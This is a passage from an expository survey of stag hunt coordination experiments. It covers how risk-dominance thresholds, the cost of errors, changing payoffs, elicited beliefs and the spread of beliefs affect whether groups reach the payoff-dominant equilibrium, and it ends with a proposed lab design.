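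These differences are probably real, but they change the threshold only slightly. A player with r = 0.52 needs to be 59% sure of a stag median, and one with r = 0.67 needs to be 56% sure. That gap of three percentage points probably explains little of why some groups always ended at stag and others always ended at hare. Differences in what people expected of one another are a more likely cause. Al-Ubaydli calls the evidence on risk attitudes suggestive, since the experiment did not vary them.

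### How the threshold affects the choice of stag

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim pooled eight earlier experiments on two-player stag hunts with a new one that varied the payoffs more systematically. They found that players chose stag more often when it was risk-dominant, but that risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for efficient play. Much of the variation between games remained after they accounted for risk dominance. In the published version of the paper, they report that the size of stag's basin of attraction, which is 1 − q\* in these games, explained part of the remaining variation.

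This is roughly what we should expect if groups start in different places and then follow their best replies. Suppose the share of stag hunters in the first round averages 55% across groups, with a standard deviation of 15 points. About 93% of groups would then start above the threshold of the low-threshold game and about 22% above that of the high-threshold game. If q\* rose gradually from 1/3 to 2/3, the share of groups that reach S,S would fall gradually too, whereas a theory that always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium predicts a sudden drop at one half. Some groups would also end up at the equilibrium that is not risk-dominant.

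Individual experiments show the same tendency. In Charness's games, which had a threshold of about 7/8, few pairs reached S,S without messages. In Al-Ubaydli's last round, where stag was the better reply to a fifty-fifty guess, 22 of the 31 groups of three had a stag median. The games differ in too many other ways for a close comparison, and Al-Ubaydli's players had already seen two rounds.

Experimenters have applied the same measure to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it is the range of beliefs about the other player for which defecting gives a higher payoff than conditional cooperation. When they varied this range by changing the number of players, the measure still predicted when cooperation was likely to emerge.

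### How much a wrong choice costs

Two games can have the same threshold and still differ in how much a player loses by choosing the worse action. Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck (2001) tested whether this difference affects play in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*. Groups of eight played one of three stag hunts for 75 rounds, with new random partners each round. The threshold was 0.8 in all three games, so H,H was always risk-dominant and the size of each basin was the same across games.

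| Cost of a wrong choice | S against S | S against H | H against S | H against H | Loss from hunting stag if 60% of the others do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 10 |
| Medium | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Low | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 3 |

Groups moved toward H,H faster and were more likely to end there when a wrong choice cost more. A theory based only on the threshold predicts no difference.

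The logit rule does predict a difference between the games. The payoff advantage of stag is 50(q − 0.8) in the first game, 25(q − 0.8) in the second and 15(q − 0.8) in the third, so moving from the third game to the first has the same effect as making players more than three times as precise. At a precision of 0.2 per unit of payoff, players who expect 60% of the others to hunt stag do so themselves 12% of the time in the first game, 27% in the second and 35% in the third. Beliefs fall in all three games, but they fall more slowly when mistakes reduce payoffs less. They also settle at a higher level, with 11% still hunting stag in the third game's equilibrium and almost nobody in the first's.

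However, slower learning cannot explain why a group that starts below the threshold climbs to S,S. A second difference between the games may matter here. S,S is worth 5 more than H,H in the high-cost game and 33 more in the low-cost game. This difference does not affect best replies, but it may affect what people choose, since anyone who hunts stag because it would be better for both players has a much stronger reason to do so in the low-cost game.

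The spread of beliefs has an effect only when it is large enough to move people across the range of beliefs over which their choices change. This range is narrow when mistakes are costly, so a moderate spread would matter most in the high-cost game.

### When the game changes every round

Most of these experiments repeat a single game, and Crawford reports that repeating an identical stag hunt has strongly favoured the risk-dominant equilibrium. Frederick Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio published an experiment in 2000 in which the payoffs and action labels changed slightly every round, so players had to recognise what the games had in common rather than repeat whatever had worked before. All seven groups reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium or seemed to be approaching it.

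Crawford suggests that blocking mechanical learning may have made the better equilibrium stand out. Players who can't go by what people did last time may instead look for the outcome that is best for the group. He considers it an open question how players draw such analogies. The result is hard to explain with models in which people carry only beliefs about a fixed pair of actions from one round to the next.

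Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), in *Coordination and Transfer*, found a related effect in group games where payoffs depend on the lowest, middle or some other ranked choice. Play depended less on which rank counted when the rank changed at random from game to game than when it stayed the same throughout. A simple model in which players transfer what they learned from one game to the next predicts this difference.

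### Measuring what players expect

None of the experiments so far recorded the players' starting beliefs, and first choices in a two-action game reveal little about them. A player with a belief of 0.35 and one with a belief of 0.95 both hunt stag in the low-threshold game.

Experimenters can ask players for their beliefs and pay them for accuracy. Suppose a player reports a probability r that the other player will hunt stag, and receives 1 − (1 − r)² if he does and 1 − r² if he does not. If she believes the probability is 0.3, reporting 0.3 earns her 0.79 on average, reporting 0.5 earns 0.75 and reporting 0 earns 0.70. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a player always earns the most on average by reporting her true belief.

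Nyarko and Schotter, in *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, used such a rule to test whether stated beliefs help predict choices. They compared a model that reinforces actions that have paid well, a model that combines reinforcement with learning about others, and a model in which players respond to the beliefs they reported. The last model predicted choices far better than the other two, including the changes from one round to the next. This supports the basic assumption of belief learning, that people act on what they expect others to do. It also suggests that formulas such as fictitious play miss much of how those expectations form.

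Reported beliefs are imperfect measures of spread. Under the rule above, someone who dislikes risk does better by moving her report towards one half, because that makes the two possible payments more equal. A group's beliefs would then look closer together than they are. Asking about beliefs may also change how people play, which is a reason to ask in separate sessions, as Szkup and Trevino did in their global-game experiment.

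Researchers can also infer confidence from choices. In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (2009), Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels offered students a choice between a sure amount and a larger prize that paid only if enough others also tried for it. They estimated the probability each student attached to success by comparing the highest sure amount she turned down with her choices over ordinary lotteries. Most students underestimated the probability of success when few others had to join and overestimated it when many did. The distribution of these beliefs across students was regular enough to forecast, for many games, whether a group would succeed.

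### The effect of spread remains untested here

None of these experiments changes the spread of starting beliefs in a two-action game while keeping the average the same, so none tests the effect that Hu and colleagues found in simulations. The closest evidence comes from group games with seven effort levels, where auctioning the right to play and growing a group slowly changed both the spread and the average of players' beliefs.

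Experimenters would need to assign the spread of beliefs. Measuring beliefs and comparing groups that happen to have a wide or narrow spread would raise the problem that Al-Ubaydli identified again, because people in a group with widely differing beliefs may also differ in other ways that affect how they play.

The case that Hu and colleagues simulated would also be difficult to reproduce in a laboratory. The first-round share of stag hunters differed by only about 8 percentage points between the narrow and wide spreads, so an experiment would need about 540 participants in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a group of 20, chance alone moves the first-round share by about 10 points, more than that difference.

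A stronger contrast between conditions would need far fewer participants. Suppose participants in the low-threshold game see a real sample of 20 choices from earlier sessions before they start. In one condition, every sample contains 5 stags. In the other, half the participants see 1 stag and half see 9. If participants take the share of stags in their sample as their belief, the average belief is 0.25 in both conditions. At precision 10, 8% of participants in the first condition hunt stag in the first round, compared with 49% in the second. At precision 5, the figures are 22% and 43%. In the model, a large population then moves to H,H in the first condition and to S,S in the second.

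The same experiment in the high-threshold game would show everyone 15 stags, or show half of them 11 and half 19. At precision 10, the model predicts that 92% of participants hunt stag in the first round when everyone sees 15, and 51% when the samples differ, which leads the population away from S,S. Running both games would help rule out simpler explanations, such as that mixed evidence just makes people more cautious. In that case the wide spread would reduce stag hunting in both games, whereas the model predicts a decrease in this game and an increase in the other. Experimenters would also have to ask participants for their beliefs, because a participant who suspects that others saw different samples may not take her own at face value.
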